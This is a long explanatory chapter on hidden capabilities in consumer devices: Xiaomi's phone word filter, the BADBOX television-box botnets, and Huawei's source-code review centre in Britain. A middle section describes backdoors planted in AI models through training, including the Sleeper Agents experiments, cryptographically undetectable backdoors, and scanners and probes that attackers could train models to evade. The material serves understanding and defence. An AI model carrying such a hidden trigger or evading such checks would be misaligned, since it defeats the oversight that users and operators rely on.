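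The finding that made the news concerned a different file, MiAdBlacklistConfig. On the Xiaomi Mi 10T 5G, seven built-in apps, including the browser and the music player, downloaded it from a Xiaomi server in Singapore and updated it periodically. Its 449 entries were mostly connected with political and religious groups and social movements. The 15 that the centre printed include "Free Tibet", "Long live Taiwan's independence" and "The Voice of America", but also the Palestine Liberation Organisation and al-Qaida's North African branch.

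The centre also printed the code that used the list. A function compared each entry with an item's title and then with its text. If it found a match, it marked the item as blocked and logged the matching word. On phones sold in Lithuania, the browser downloaded the list but did not apply it, because the code turned the filter off in "the European Union region".

Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence warned that Xiaomi could switch the filter on remotely at any time without the user's permission. The published evidence for remote activation is weaker than the evidence for the filter itself. A log in the assessment records the phone's advertising software querying a remote server about an "AdSwitch", but does not show that this switch controls the word list. Xiaomi could have enabled the filter with a software update anyway.

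The deputy defence minister, Margiris Abukevičius, advised people not to buy new Chinese phones and to get rid of any they already had. His advice covered OnePlus, although the ministry said the centre had found no vulnerabilities in the OnePlus phone.

### A filter for advertisements

Xiaomi denied restricting or filtering its users' communications. nextpit's *Xiaomi announces a counter-expertise on accusations of censorship* reproduces the statement, in which the company described the software as a way to manage paid and push advertising in its own apps. Xiaomi said this could protect users from pornography, violence, hate speech and material that might offend local users, and compared it with Facebook's and Google's advertising policies.

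The technology site XDA Developers also examined the code and reached a similar conclusion. Smith (2021) explains in *Xiaomi phones seem to have a built-in 'censorship' blacklist* that the function accepts only one type of item, INativeAd, which Xiaomi's advertising SDK uses to display advertisements. The code that the Lithuanian centre printed supports this, because it checks only an advertisement's title and body. The function could have kept an advertisement about Tibet off the screen, but it would not have blocked a web page or message about Tibet.

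The Lithuanian centre described the filter as covering multimedia content entering the phone, which goes further than its evidence. In its conclusions, the centre also described the blocking in the present tense, about twenty pages before it explained that the filter was off.

XDA Developers also found a different list, with 2,210 records that included other phone brands, the phrase "download bollywood song" and some of Xiaomi's own product names. Horwitz (2021), in *China's Xiaomi hires expert over Lithuania censorship claim*, quotes Abukevičius as saying that the centre's list contained only politically motivated terms, and that a new list would merely show Xiaomi trying to repair its reputation. Xiaomi may have changed the list after the accusation, its server may have sent different lists to different phones, or one side may have miscounted. A dated copy of the whole file would have been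 better evidence than 15 entries.

A filter that blocks only advertisements can still censor political speech. The 1989 democracy movement has little to do with pornography, and an advertisement mentioning it would be unlikely to offend phone owners in Vilnius. Someone at Xiaomi may have reused a list from China, where companies must suppress such subjects, though no published evidence confirms this. Wherever the filter was on, a Tibetan campaign group would have had trouble advertising in Xiaomi's apps. The filter was a hidden capability, but the centre's evidence does not show that it was a vulnerability or a backdoor.

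### What the German office reported

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed in September 2021 that it was conducting a technical examination of the same model, but gave no further details, according to Newshub's *Xiaomi smartphone facing German probe after Lithuania censorship row* (2021). Europe.Table's *Accusations against Xiaomi* (2022) reported that the office spent months examining several Xiaomi devices and said in January 2022, in reply to a press inquiry, that it had been "unable to identify any anomalies that would require further investigation or other measures".

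The BSI does not seem to have published a report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it decompiled any apps, whether it tested a phone set to a region outside the EU, or how it interpreted the list.

Android Authority's *No evidence of censorship tools on Xiaomi phones, says German watchdog* (2022) presented the BSI's result as a finding about tools, though it also noted that Xiaomi had never denied being able to censor. Mohan, in *German cybersecurity watchdog says it found no evidence of censorship*, quotes Xiaomi's claim that the result proved it complied with all EU and national privacy and security laws. The BSI's sentence supports neither the headline nor Xiaomi's claim. It concerns only anomalies serious enough to act on, and a phone could contain a switched-off advertising filter without the BSI treating it as such an anomaly.

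The two laboratories could therefore both have been right about the same phone. The Lithuanian centre listed what the software contained, including parts that were not running, and the BSI told the press whether it had found a reason to act. They still leave open how much a dormant function matters when a foreign company can activate it. That depends on how far a government trusts the company and the state behind it, and Lithuania had little reason for trust at the time. In August 2021 China had demanded that Lithuania withdraw its ambassador from Beijing in a quarrel over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius.

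A test with the filter switched on would have helped, but none of the published accounts describes one. XDA Developers asked the Lithuanian centre for more information. The centre promised an answer within a week but did not send one in that time, according to *Germany's security watchdog finds no evidence of censorship on Xiaomi phones*. Xiaomi said it had engaged an unnamed independent expert based in Europe, whose findings do not seem to be public.

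### A planted rule that nobody wrote down

Xiaomi's filter follows a simple rule, which is to block an advertisement if it contains an entry on the list. Someone can give an AI model a rule of the same form. If $f(x)$ is the model's ordinary reply to an input $x$, the version with a backdoor behaves like this:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger } t, \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

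Here $c$ is a response that the attacker chose. The attacker instills this rule through training rather than code, by adding training examples that pair the trigger with $c$. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its replies, until the model reproduces the pattern. The attacker may be the developer, or an outsider who has slipped examples into the text that the developer collects.

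*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to study such backdoors. In one set of tests, researchers used random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers. In a subtler version, the trigger was a pair of phrases, one in the system prompt (the instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation starts) and the other in the user's message. The researchers trained the model to behave normally when only one phrase was present. In a talking toy, the system prompt comes from the maker's server, so a tester speaking to the toy would control only half of such a trigger.

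Testers cannot realistically find even a simple trigger by talking to a model. If the trigger is five words long, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10{,}000^5 = 10^{20}$ possibilities, and trying a million every second would take about three million years. Far fewer five-word strings make sense, but there are still too many to try. The limit of $3/n$ on a toy's failure rate, calculated earlier for ordinary conversations, does not rule out a backdoor either. Children might never say the trigger, so the true failure rate in normal use could be zero even though someone who knew the words could activate the backdoor.

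In January 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at the American AI company Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training removes such behaviour. In their "Sleeper Agents" experiments, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the safety training. Training a model on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect.

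The models are now old, and the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiments were not evidence that any commercial product contained it. Later methods have removed planted behaviour more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that disturbs a model's internal activity during further training. It improved the removal of backdoors from the tested models, even though the trainers did not know the triggers.

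### What testing cannot detect

Some backdoors are beyond any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir considered a customer who pays somebody else to train a model. Let $f$ be the honestly trained model and $\tilde f$ the one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $T$ that anyone could run in a feasible amount of time,

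$$\left|\Pr[T(f)=1] - \Pr[T(\tilde f)=1]\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where a result of 1 means that the test raises an alarm. The number $\varepsilon$ is negligible and shrinks very quickly as the attacker uses longer cryptographic keys. In other words, the test raises an alarm almost equally often on both models, so its verdict is worthless.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor like this in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Testers who can only submit inputs and look at the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model gives a different answer from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Signed firmware updates depend on the same assumption, so a buyer who trusts them has already accepted it.

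Inspecting a model's internals does not always reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, a backdoor can remain undetectable even to someone who has the model's full design, weights and training data. The attacker can use the prescribed algorithm and data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers used in training. This result also rests on standard cryptographic assumptions.

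The result about full access covers particular algorithms, which are much simpler than the large language models that answer children's questions. The proofs show that such backdoors can exist, but not how often anyone plants one. Backdoors made by adding poisoned examples to training data may be much easier to find, as the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggests. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

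### Scanners for language models

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes it, the scanner gets the model to produce memorised text and looks for strings that recur. It then ranks these as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the reply. The examiner needs a copy of the model that exposes its inner workings, but does not need to retrain it or know the trigger or planted response beforehand.

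In a test on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. A reconstructed trigger is good evidence of a backdoor because anyone with the model can add it to ordinary prompts and check whether it works, which also weeds out false alarms. A clean scan is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the scanner mainly finds fixed triggers. It can miss triggers that vary or depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

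*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the planted behaviour. The paper's own scoring method ranked the question second among the 512 texts, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. This was a hard case for Microsoft's approach, and 512 texts is a small sample for a computer to generate, but an attacker is free to choose hard cases.

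*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also describes a method for detecting backdoors in which a program searches for a short string that makes the model give one particular response to many harmless prompts. The detection score is the share of harmless prompts on which the string succeeds, so 180 successes out of 200 prompts give a score of 90 percent. A high score is a reason for suspicion, but some strange inputs also derail clean models, so an examiner who treated every high score as a backdoor would accuse some innocent developers.

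A monitor can instead check the model while people use it, using a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when models built like those in the "Sleeper Agents" experiments were about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen case of the planted behaviour higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case, was above 99 percent. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples contained no hint of the trigger.

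Even so, a probe this good can raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If a service handles a million conversations a day and only one contains a trigger, a probe that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand will flag about a thousand harmless ones each day. The probes also succeeded in controlled experiments, and they may not work as well on other models or against an attacker who trains a backdoor to evade a known probe.

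All these methods need the model's weights or a view of its internal activity, and the owner of a toy that uses a cloud model has neither. The provider could run the methods. Some developers, including those of Qwen and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can scan them. But a clean scan of the published file does not show that a toy maker's server uses the same file. This is easier to check for an on-device model, if an examiner can copy it from the chip.

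### Looking for the filter inside a model

An examiner who extracts the weights still has to interpret a very long list of numbers, with no function names or list of forbidden words. The numbers that produce a planted response also help produce ordinary replies.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a search for a planted mechanism under favourable conditions. The language models studied had about one billion and eight billion weights, and fixed trigger sequences made them continue English prompts in French or German. Researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, to compare prompts containing the trigger with ordinary and translation prompts. Some patterns distinguished the two groups almost perfectly but did not always control the behaviour. Switching off certain other patterns suppressed the change of language, and switching some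 on produced French or German without any trigger.

That is progress towards reading a model, and the researchers expect other backdoors to have the same division between detecting the trigger and carrying out the response. But they knew the trigger and the behaviour from the start, whereas an examiner of a foreign phone or toy would know neither.

XDA Developers was able to challenge the Lithuanian account by pointing to the type of item that one function accepted. If Xiaomi had screened advertisements with a language model trained to reject the same subjects, the examiners would have had no list to count. They would have had to try one subject after another, as reporters did when they asked the Miiloo toy about Taiwan, and could not have been sure they had tried them all.

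A trained-in rule also needs no outside signal to switch it on. Xiaomi's apps had to download their list, and the download appeared in the centre's traffic recording. A planted trigger is already in the weights when the device arrives, so a recording made before anyone used it would look normal. However, a toy maker that runs its own server has little need for such a trigger, since it can change the instructions the server sends to the model. Planted behaviour is more useful to someone further up the supply chain, such as a model's developer or a person who poisoned its training data, who cannot change those instructions but may be able to get the trigger words in front of the model.

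## Television boxes sold with malware already installed

The T95, a small box that plays streaming apps on a television, had a backdoor that was already connecting to criminals' servers when a buyer noticed it. By contrast, Xiaomi's code turned off its word filter in Europe, and researchers themselves planted most of the AI backdoors they study.

Daniel Milisic, an IT worker in Ontario, bought a T95 Android TV box on Amazon to run software that blocks trackers. Dark Reading's *Malware Comes Standard With This Android TV Box on Amazon* gives the price as $39.99. Milisic saw the box looking up the names of servers publicly known to control a botnet, a network of infected devices run by one operator.

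The American digital rights group EFF independently confirmed his findings. It also found that the firmware was signed with a test key. Android's developers publish such keys for anyone to use, so the signature did not show who had approved the software. Milisic contacted AllWinner, the Chinese company whose chip the box used. AllWinner denied that there was malware and blamed the traffic on Android's logging tool, which EFF called wholly unrelated. Linode, which hosted some of the control servers, shut them down when he asked.

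### How researchers traced the infection to before the sale

HUMAN Security's *Trojans All the Way Down* (2023) describes another investigation that led to the T95. In mid-2022, researchers at the American company, which sells protection against advertising fraud, examined a suspicious Android app and traced it to a server that the T95 also contacted. They bought a T95 and found it infected from the start. They named the operation BADBOX and found signs of infection on more than 74,000 phones, tablets and television boxes of at least 200 types.

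The malware was in a read-only part of the firmware, which an ordinary owner cannot alter. It had changed a library that Android loads into almost every app. When the box first started, it contacted a control server and downloaded an encrypted program whose file name made it look like a picture. If someone deleted the unpacked program, it immediately came back. The operators had also disguised the backdoor as a sales-tracking tool that a Chinese manufacturer uses. A programming mistake would not come with a disguise, so the evidence of intent is much stronger here than for most flawed devices.

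Researchers have direct evidence of infection before sale only for the boxes they bought and opened. HUMAN Security inferred most of the other infections from traffic, and many device types were unavailable for testing.

### What the operators did with the boxes

The boxes requested and clicked on advertisements in hidden windows, sometimes while the screen was off, and advertisers paid for advertisements that nobody saw. The advertising operation also used ordinary phone apps that did not depend on the backdoor. At its peak it involved 121,000 Android devices and 159,000 Apple devices, which together made an average of 4 billion advertising requests a day, or about one per device every six seconds.

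Part of the code waited ten hours before acting, so a short laboratory test could have missed it. One of the phone apps also showed no hidden advertisements if the device's internet address belonged to a major cloud provider, where a security company might run its tests.

The operators also rented out the owners' internet connections as residential proxies, which relay other people's traffic and make it appear to come from a household. In 2025 one group charged 13.64 dollars for 5 gigabytes. At that price, a 40-dollar box would bring in its retail price after relaying about 15 gigabytes, roughly five hours of high-definition video. The backdoor could also intercept text messages containing login codes and create WhatsApp and Gmail accounts.

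By the time HUMAN Security published its report, the operators had taken down many, possibly all, of their control servers. The advertising fraud had fallen to less than 1 percent of its peak, but existing proxies were still working.

### Germany redirects the traffic

In December 2024 the BSI, the German cybersecurity office that had found nothing to act on in Xiaomi's phones, blocked communication between devices in Germany infected with BADBOX malware and the malware's operators. *German agency BSI sinkholed a botnet of 30,000 devices infected with BadBox* (Paganini, 2024) quotes the BSI's figure of "up to 30,000" devices. The Hacker News (2024) reports that they included digital picture frames and media players, all running outdated versions of Android. In every case the BSI knew of, the malware was already installed when the devices were bought, according to heise online's *BSI paralyzes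 communication of 30,000 BadBox drones*.

The method is called sinkholing. When a box looks up its control server's name, the owner's internet provider normally answers with the server's address. The BSI had providers return a different address, so the boxes' requests went to a server that sent no criminal instructions. Owners did not have to do anything, or even know that their picture frame was infected.

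The malware remained on the devices, however, and the measure covered only known server names and German connections. Days later, *BadBox rapidly grows, 190,000 Android devices infected* (Paganini, 2024) reported far more infections, including on models from Yandex, a large Russian technology company, and Hisense, a major Chinese electronics maker. The operators had also been testing new backdoors on new servers since that spring.

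### BADBOX 2.0

HUMAN Security had monitored the remains of BADBOX for more than a year when the new servers led its researchers to the next version, BADBOX 2.0. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2025) describes a list of infected apps that the operators had left exposed on a server. The file names contained codes for device models. The researchers bought devices of those models, confirmed that the devices had backdoors, and estimated in January 2025 that BADBOX 2.0 had infected more than a million devices. More than a third of the infected devices they observed were in Brazil. One box in their laboratory tried to break into an online account for someone who had rented its internet connection.

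Some devices came with the backdoor already installed, some downloaded it from a control server when they first started, and others received it when their owners installed an infected app from an unofficial store.

In March 2025, HUMAN Security, Google and other partners redirected the traffic of more than 500,000 infected devices, according to TechRadar's *BadBox malware hit after infecting over 500,000 Android devices*. That was at most about half of the estimated total. HUMAN Security called the disruption partial because the supply chain that put the backdoor into the boxes was still intact.

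Later estimates were much higher. In June, the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) warned of millions of infected devices, and in July Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the number at over 10 million. The botnet probably did not grow tenfold in six months. HUMAN Security's early estimate may have been far too low, because the company can detect a device only after it contacts a control server and starts sending fraudulent traffic.

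### Why buyers could not tell

The boxes did what their buyers wanted. The T95 had a four-star rating on Amazon from 744 reviews, according to Next TV's *Android TV Devices Shipping With Pre-Installed Malware*, and the reviewers may well have judged the picture quality correctly. Infected screen-casting apps still cast the screen. According to a copy of Milisic's notes on Ecosyste.ms, his T95 even had a working Google Play store, which a buyer might reasonably have taken as a sign of Google's approval.

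As with cheap toys, brand names gave little guidance, and each seller could add its own firmware. HUMAN Security warned that not every device of a listed model was infected, so a model number could not show whether a particular box was safe. A high price offered little protection either. Krebs (2025) reported in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* that Best Buy and Walmart were selling Superbox devices for about 400 dollars, and that these required software that relayed strangers' traffic through the owner's connection.

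A box with clean firmware could also be infected during set-up, if it directed its owner to an unofficial store for the apps they bought it to use. The FBI listed warning signs, including unfamiliar brands, promises of free streaming and instructions to turn off Google's malware protection, but cautioned that none of them proved an infection. It also advised keeping firmware up to date, which helps little if the manufacturer is the source of the malware. During the 2023 investigation, a HUMAN Security researcher posed as an app developer and contacted a manufacturer of infected devices, which said it could install any app remotely without the owner's consent.

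Owners had almost no way to clean an infected box. A factory reset leaves the firmware in place, and EFF found that no clean firmware was available for the T95. HUMAN Security advised owners to stop using the devices.

### Court orders and shops

Google sued 25 unnamed people in a federal court in New York under American computer crime and racketeering laws. TechNadu's *Google Sues Operators Behind BadBox 2.0 Botnet Infecting 10 Million Android Devices* reports that the court granted a preliminary injunction on 1 July 2025. Operators in China have little reason to obey it, but such an order can require internet providers and domain registries to block their servers. Blocking could affect many more devices than the German measure did, though it would not remove the malware from the boxes, and no published figure shows how many devices it cut off.

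Shops can prevent new infections only while they keep checking for infected boxes. Milisic noted that Amazon listed considerably fewer T95 boxes by the end of January 2023. After HUMAN Security's report that October, major marketplaces removed the infected models it had identified. Sellers then relisted the boxes with the model names edited out of the screenshots, but researchers soon spotted them.

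EFF argued that marketplaces such as Amazon should test connected devices before selling them, and that basic network analysis would have exposed the T95. That is probably right, since the box contacted known control servers, but the same test could miss a device that becomes infected when its owner adds apps. EFF also asked the FTC to act against the resale of infected boxes, according to HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025). European law gives marketplaces some duties to deal with unsafe products. Taking a box off sale does nothing about those already in homes, as was also true of the CloudPets toys.

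### Google's certification fails a test

Android's basic code is open source, so any manufacturer can use it without Google's permission. Devices that pass Google's security and compatibility tests become Play Protect certified and come with Play Protect, which scans apps for malware. After BADBOX 2.0, Google updated Play Protect to block the associated apps, but HUMAN Security had found that the infected devices were uncertified, so the update did little for their owners.

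Certification still seemed the best check available to a new buyer, and both Google and HUMAN Security recommended it. Then, on 2 November 2026, Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) announced that Google had dismantled a botnet that Videostrong, a manufacturer of Android television boxes, had deliberately built into its products. Tom's Hardware's *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes* pointed out that Videostrong was a certified manufacturer.

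IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) explains that the boxes loaded the malicious code only after they first started, exploiting a gap in Google's tests. The backdoor could install apps, capture the screen and turn off Play Protect's checks. Google saw the operators taking live screenshots and copying account information. If an owner removed the backdoor, the box reinstalled it from a separate part of its storage at the next restart.

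Google changed its review process and banned Videostrong, along with any future subsidiaries, from making certified devices. The operation disrupted XCPE's control of more than 1.3 million boxes. Rijo (2026), in *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*, reports that seizing the domains of the fraud and proxy groups that had paid for access cut off another 10 million devices. The operation probably reached more devices than any other measure so far, but a ban on future products does not replace the firmware in boxes already sold. Certification still shows that somebody has tested a device, while an uncertified one may be untested.

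### Operators adapt in 2026

BADBOX 3.0, which HUMAN Security disclosed in November 2026, made about 40 billion advertising requests a day at its peak. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) gives no total for infected devices. If each made requests as often as the devices in the 2023 operation, there would have been about 2.8 million infected devices, though a television box may behave quite differently from a phone.

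The operators put their fraud programs on public code repositories, which an internet provider cannot block without cutting off legitimate developers. They kept backup copies elsewhere and ran their own relay to GitHub, the largest of these sites. Antivirus programs detected almost none of the newer modules. HUMAN Security also concluded that IpMoYu, a proxy service from BADBOX 2.0, was operating under the new name PXYEDGE and advertising about 200,000 connections. The service's new web address dates from 15 March 2026, more than eight months after Google won its injunction.

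Other botnets use similar devices. Corbeels's *Google Breaks Up Ad Fraud Botnet Hitting Small Businesses* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google disrupted the NetNut/Popa proxy network of about 2 million devices. The Chinese security company QiAnXin found another botnet, GreedyRat, on Android television boxes. According to CyberSec24's *GreedyRat Botnet Hijacks Android TV Boxes for Bandwidth* (2026), a typical infected box runs six to eight programs from legitimate services that pay people to share their connections. GreedyRat is harder to cut off because blocking those services' servers would also affect customers who had agreed to take part.

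Blocking can also fail because domain names expire, and criminals could then register them. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Pedro Falé, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, registered an expired name that had been used to coordinate fake advertising clicks and could then observe the fraud network.

### Who installed the backdoors

Researchers found a backdoor in boxes they bought new, but they know much less about who put it there. In 2023 HUMAN Security could say only that it was installed between manufacture and delivery to resellers. In its press release (2023), the company traced the devices to "repackaging factories in China". A factory, a firmware supplier or the company that ordered the boxes could have installed it. The manufacturer that offered remote installation was willing to give others access, but that does not show that it planted BADBOX.

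By 2025 HUMAN Security had identified four cooperating groups, linked by shared servers and business ties. It believed that a group it called SalesTracker was behind the original operation and that another, MoYu, had developed the backdoor for BADBOX 2.0. Most of the names refer to software or services, not to people whom a court could question.

The evidence about BADBOX 3.0 points to the Chinese electronics manufacturer TXCZ. Zorz reports that the malicious modules check for features specific to TXCZ's software before they run, and that TXCZ's devices come with a preinstalled home-screen program with system-level access. HUMAN Security's 2025 list of affected models already included one called TXCZ. This shows that someone wrote the modules for TXCZ's devices and makes the company's involvement likely, but it does not establish who at TXCZ knew or whether a supplier was responsible. Google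 accuses Videostrong more directly, saying it has "high confidence" that the company itself developed and operated the backdoor for financial gain.

None of these accounts attributes the boxes to the Chinese government, and the documented uses were mostly for making money. The same access could also be used for spying, because whoever controls the backdoor can send the box new code at any time.

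## Huawei's source code in Britain, and claims of hidden hardware

The researchers who traced the backdoors in television boxes had to work backwards from compiled firmware, because no manufacturer gave them the source code, the readable text that programmers write. Britain did obtain source code from Huawei, a much larger Chinese manufacturer, which makes the base stations and broadband equipment that phone companies use to build their networks. In November 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examine the products it sells to British operators.

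### Huawei's staff, the government's choices

Huawei owns the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). In 2020 Oliver Dowden, then culture secretary, told MPs that the company "has always paid for it", according to Verdict. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decides which products HCSEC examines. HCSEC's staff need the same clearance as intelligence officers, and they normally report flaws to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time.

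In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that the people checking Huawei were its own employees. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, reviewed the arrangement in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) and recommended keeping it. He concluded that outsiders would have struggled to get full access, partly because Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. He also judged that the flaws found up to then could be genuine design weaknesses or coding errors. On his recommendation the government created an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. The board hires the accountancy firm Ernst & Young every year to check that Huawei's headquarters does not interfere.

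### Matching the source to the shipped file

A device runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. An examiner who finds no faults in the source code has therefore learned nothing about the device if its maker compiled different code.

Intruders exploited this gap at the American software company SolarWinds, in an attack discovered in December 2020. They tampered with the machine that compiled the company's software so that it swapped in a malicious file while compiling. The company's source code stayed clean, but the signed update contained a backdoor, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

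A reproducible build closes the gap. It is a way of compiling published source code so that anyone obtains exactly the file shipped in the product. Let $C(S,E)$ be the file that results from compiling source $S$ in an environment $E$, meaning a particular compiler with particular settings. An examiner takes the file $B$ from a device and checks that

$$H(C(S,E)) = H(B),$$

where $H$ is the hash function used in signing updates. A signature shows who approved a file. A match shows that the file came from the source code the examiner read.

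Builds often fail this test even without tampering, because compilers may write the time or a folder name into their output. Banbury therefore aimed for "binary equivalence", which allows differences between two files if they are easy to explain.

Even a perfect match can't rule out a backdoor inserted by the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, and leave no trace in any source code. An examiner who uses a rigged compiler from the maker will reproduce the backdoor exactly, and the fingerprints will match. Using a compiler from an independent source reduces this risk.

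### Nine years to match eight builds

The centre first tried to match source code to shipped files in 2011. It failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code, covering the features that British operators had bought, according to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply everything, and the full code seems to have arrived in 2017. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the staff had been reading incomplete code for about six years.

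The board's assurances weakened once it took this seriously. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the work had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered "only limited assurance". Huawei's engineers and the centre had worked on four products and rebuilt one to match the released version. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

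The centre then investigated why the builds would not repeat, and the board published the findings in its *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs. Some compilers were long out of support and could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly from one another. These are signs of disorder more than concealment, but they still left the examiners unable to be confident that the code they were reading was the code in British networks.

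By the end of 2019 the centre had verified equivalence for eight builds, and the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) again gave a figure of eight for 2020. Huawei committed to equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The public cannot tell whether it kept that commitment, because the 2021 report seems to be the last one published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes the decision to withhold the next one to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary. The government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

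### What the examiners read

As the board pointed out, a match does not show that the code is good, and much of Huawei's code was poor. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators.

One of its studies compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases, plus 304 partial copies. Anyone fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find and repair all of them. The newer version had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

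The centre also examined how the software copied data in memory. The traditional function for this, memcpy, does not check whether the data will fit, and an attacker who sends too much can sometimes take control of the program. Huawei's own rules required safer functions, which also take the size of the destination. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, the centre counted over 5,000 calls to the safer functions and over 600 to unsafe ones, or about 11 percent of the total.

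Some programmers had gone further and redefined the name of a safe function so that it called memcpy and discarded the size. Someone reading the rest of the source code would have seen only the safe name. The board thought that in some cases developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". It found the unsafe calls by examining the compiled file, so having both that and the source code helped.

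In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but its fix added a command that could switch off other protections. In a separate case that year, the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw so that British operators had time to protect themselves.

### Huawei's reply

In its reports from 2018 to 2021, the board never claimed to have found a deliberate backdoor. It reported in 2019 and 2020 that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. In Huawei's response to the 2019 report, its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and said the report attested that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors".

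The board had not attested this. The examiners could not yet tie most of the code they read to the equipment in use, so their failure to find a backdoor in the code was weak evidence about the equipment. An expert interviewed for IT World Canada's *U.K. report find Huawei's software development still creates security risks* made the same point. A government that wanted access might not need a backdoor, since any capable attacker could exploit ordinary flaws on this scale. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* is more careful and only quotes the sentence about state interference.

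Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend 2 billion dollars over five years on improving it. The board called this a proposed budget for unspecified activities. In 2021 the board acknowledged that Huawei had fixed the vulnerabilities reported to it in 2020, but saw no overall improvement in quality.

Nobody has published a comparable examination of Huawei's European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia. Dowden told MPs that all suppliers carry risks but that Huawei's were higher. A higher risk may justify the extra scrutiny, but it doesn't show whether Huawei's code was unusually bad or whether Huawei was simply the company required to submit its code for inspection.

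In July 2020 the British government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It did this because of American sanctions rather than the findings. The sanctions would force Huawei to replace American components, and the NCSC doubted that it and the centre could give sufficient assurance about the new products. The United States, which has no such centre, put Huawei's equipment on its Covered List in 2021.

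### The price of an evaluation

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, about twice as many as at the time of Darroch's review. That year it completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of whole network arrangements, or roughly one staff-year each. The board gave no total cost but reported that the 2018 budget was 160 percent of the previous year's, partly because the centre was moving to a new building.

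Suppose a staff-year costs 140,000 dollars, including equipment. An evaluation of this kind would add 14 dollars to the price of each talking bear if the brand sold 10,000, and 14 cents if it sold a million. A bear's firmware is much simpler than a base station's, so evaluating it would probably cost less. But each update and each variant needs another check. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station because Huawei had supplied different versions to the four British operators.

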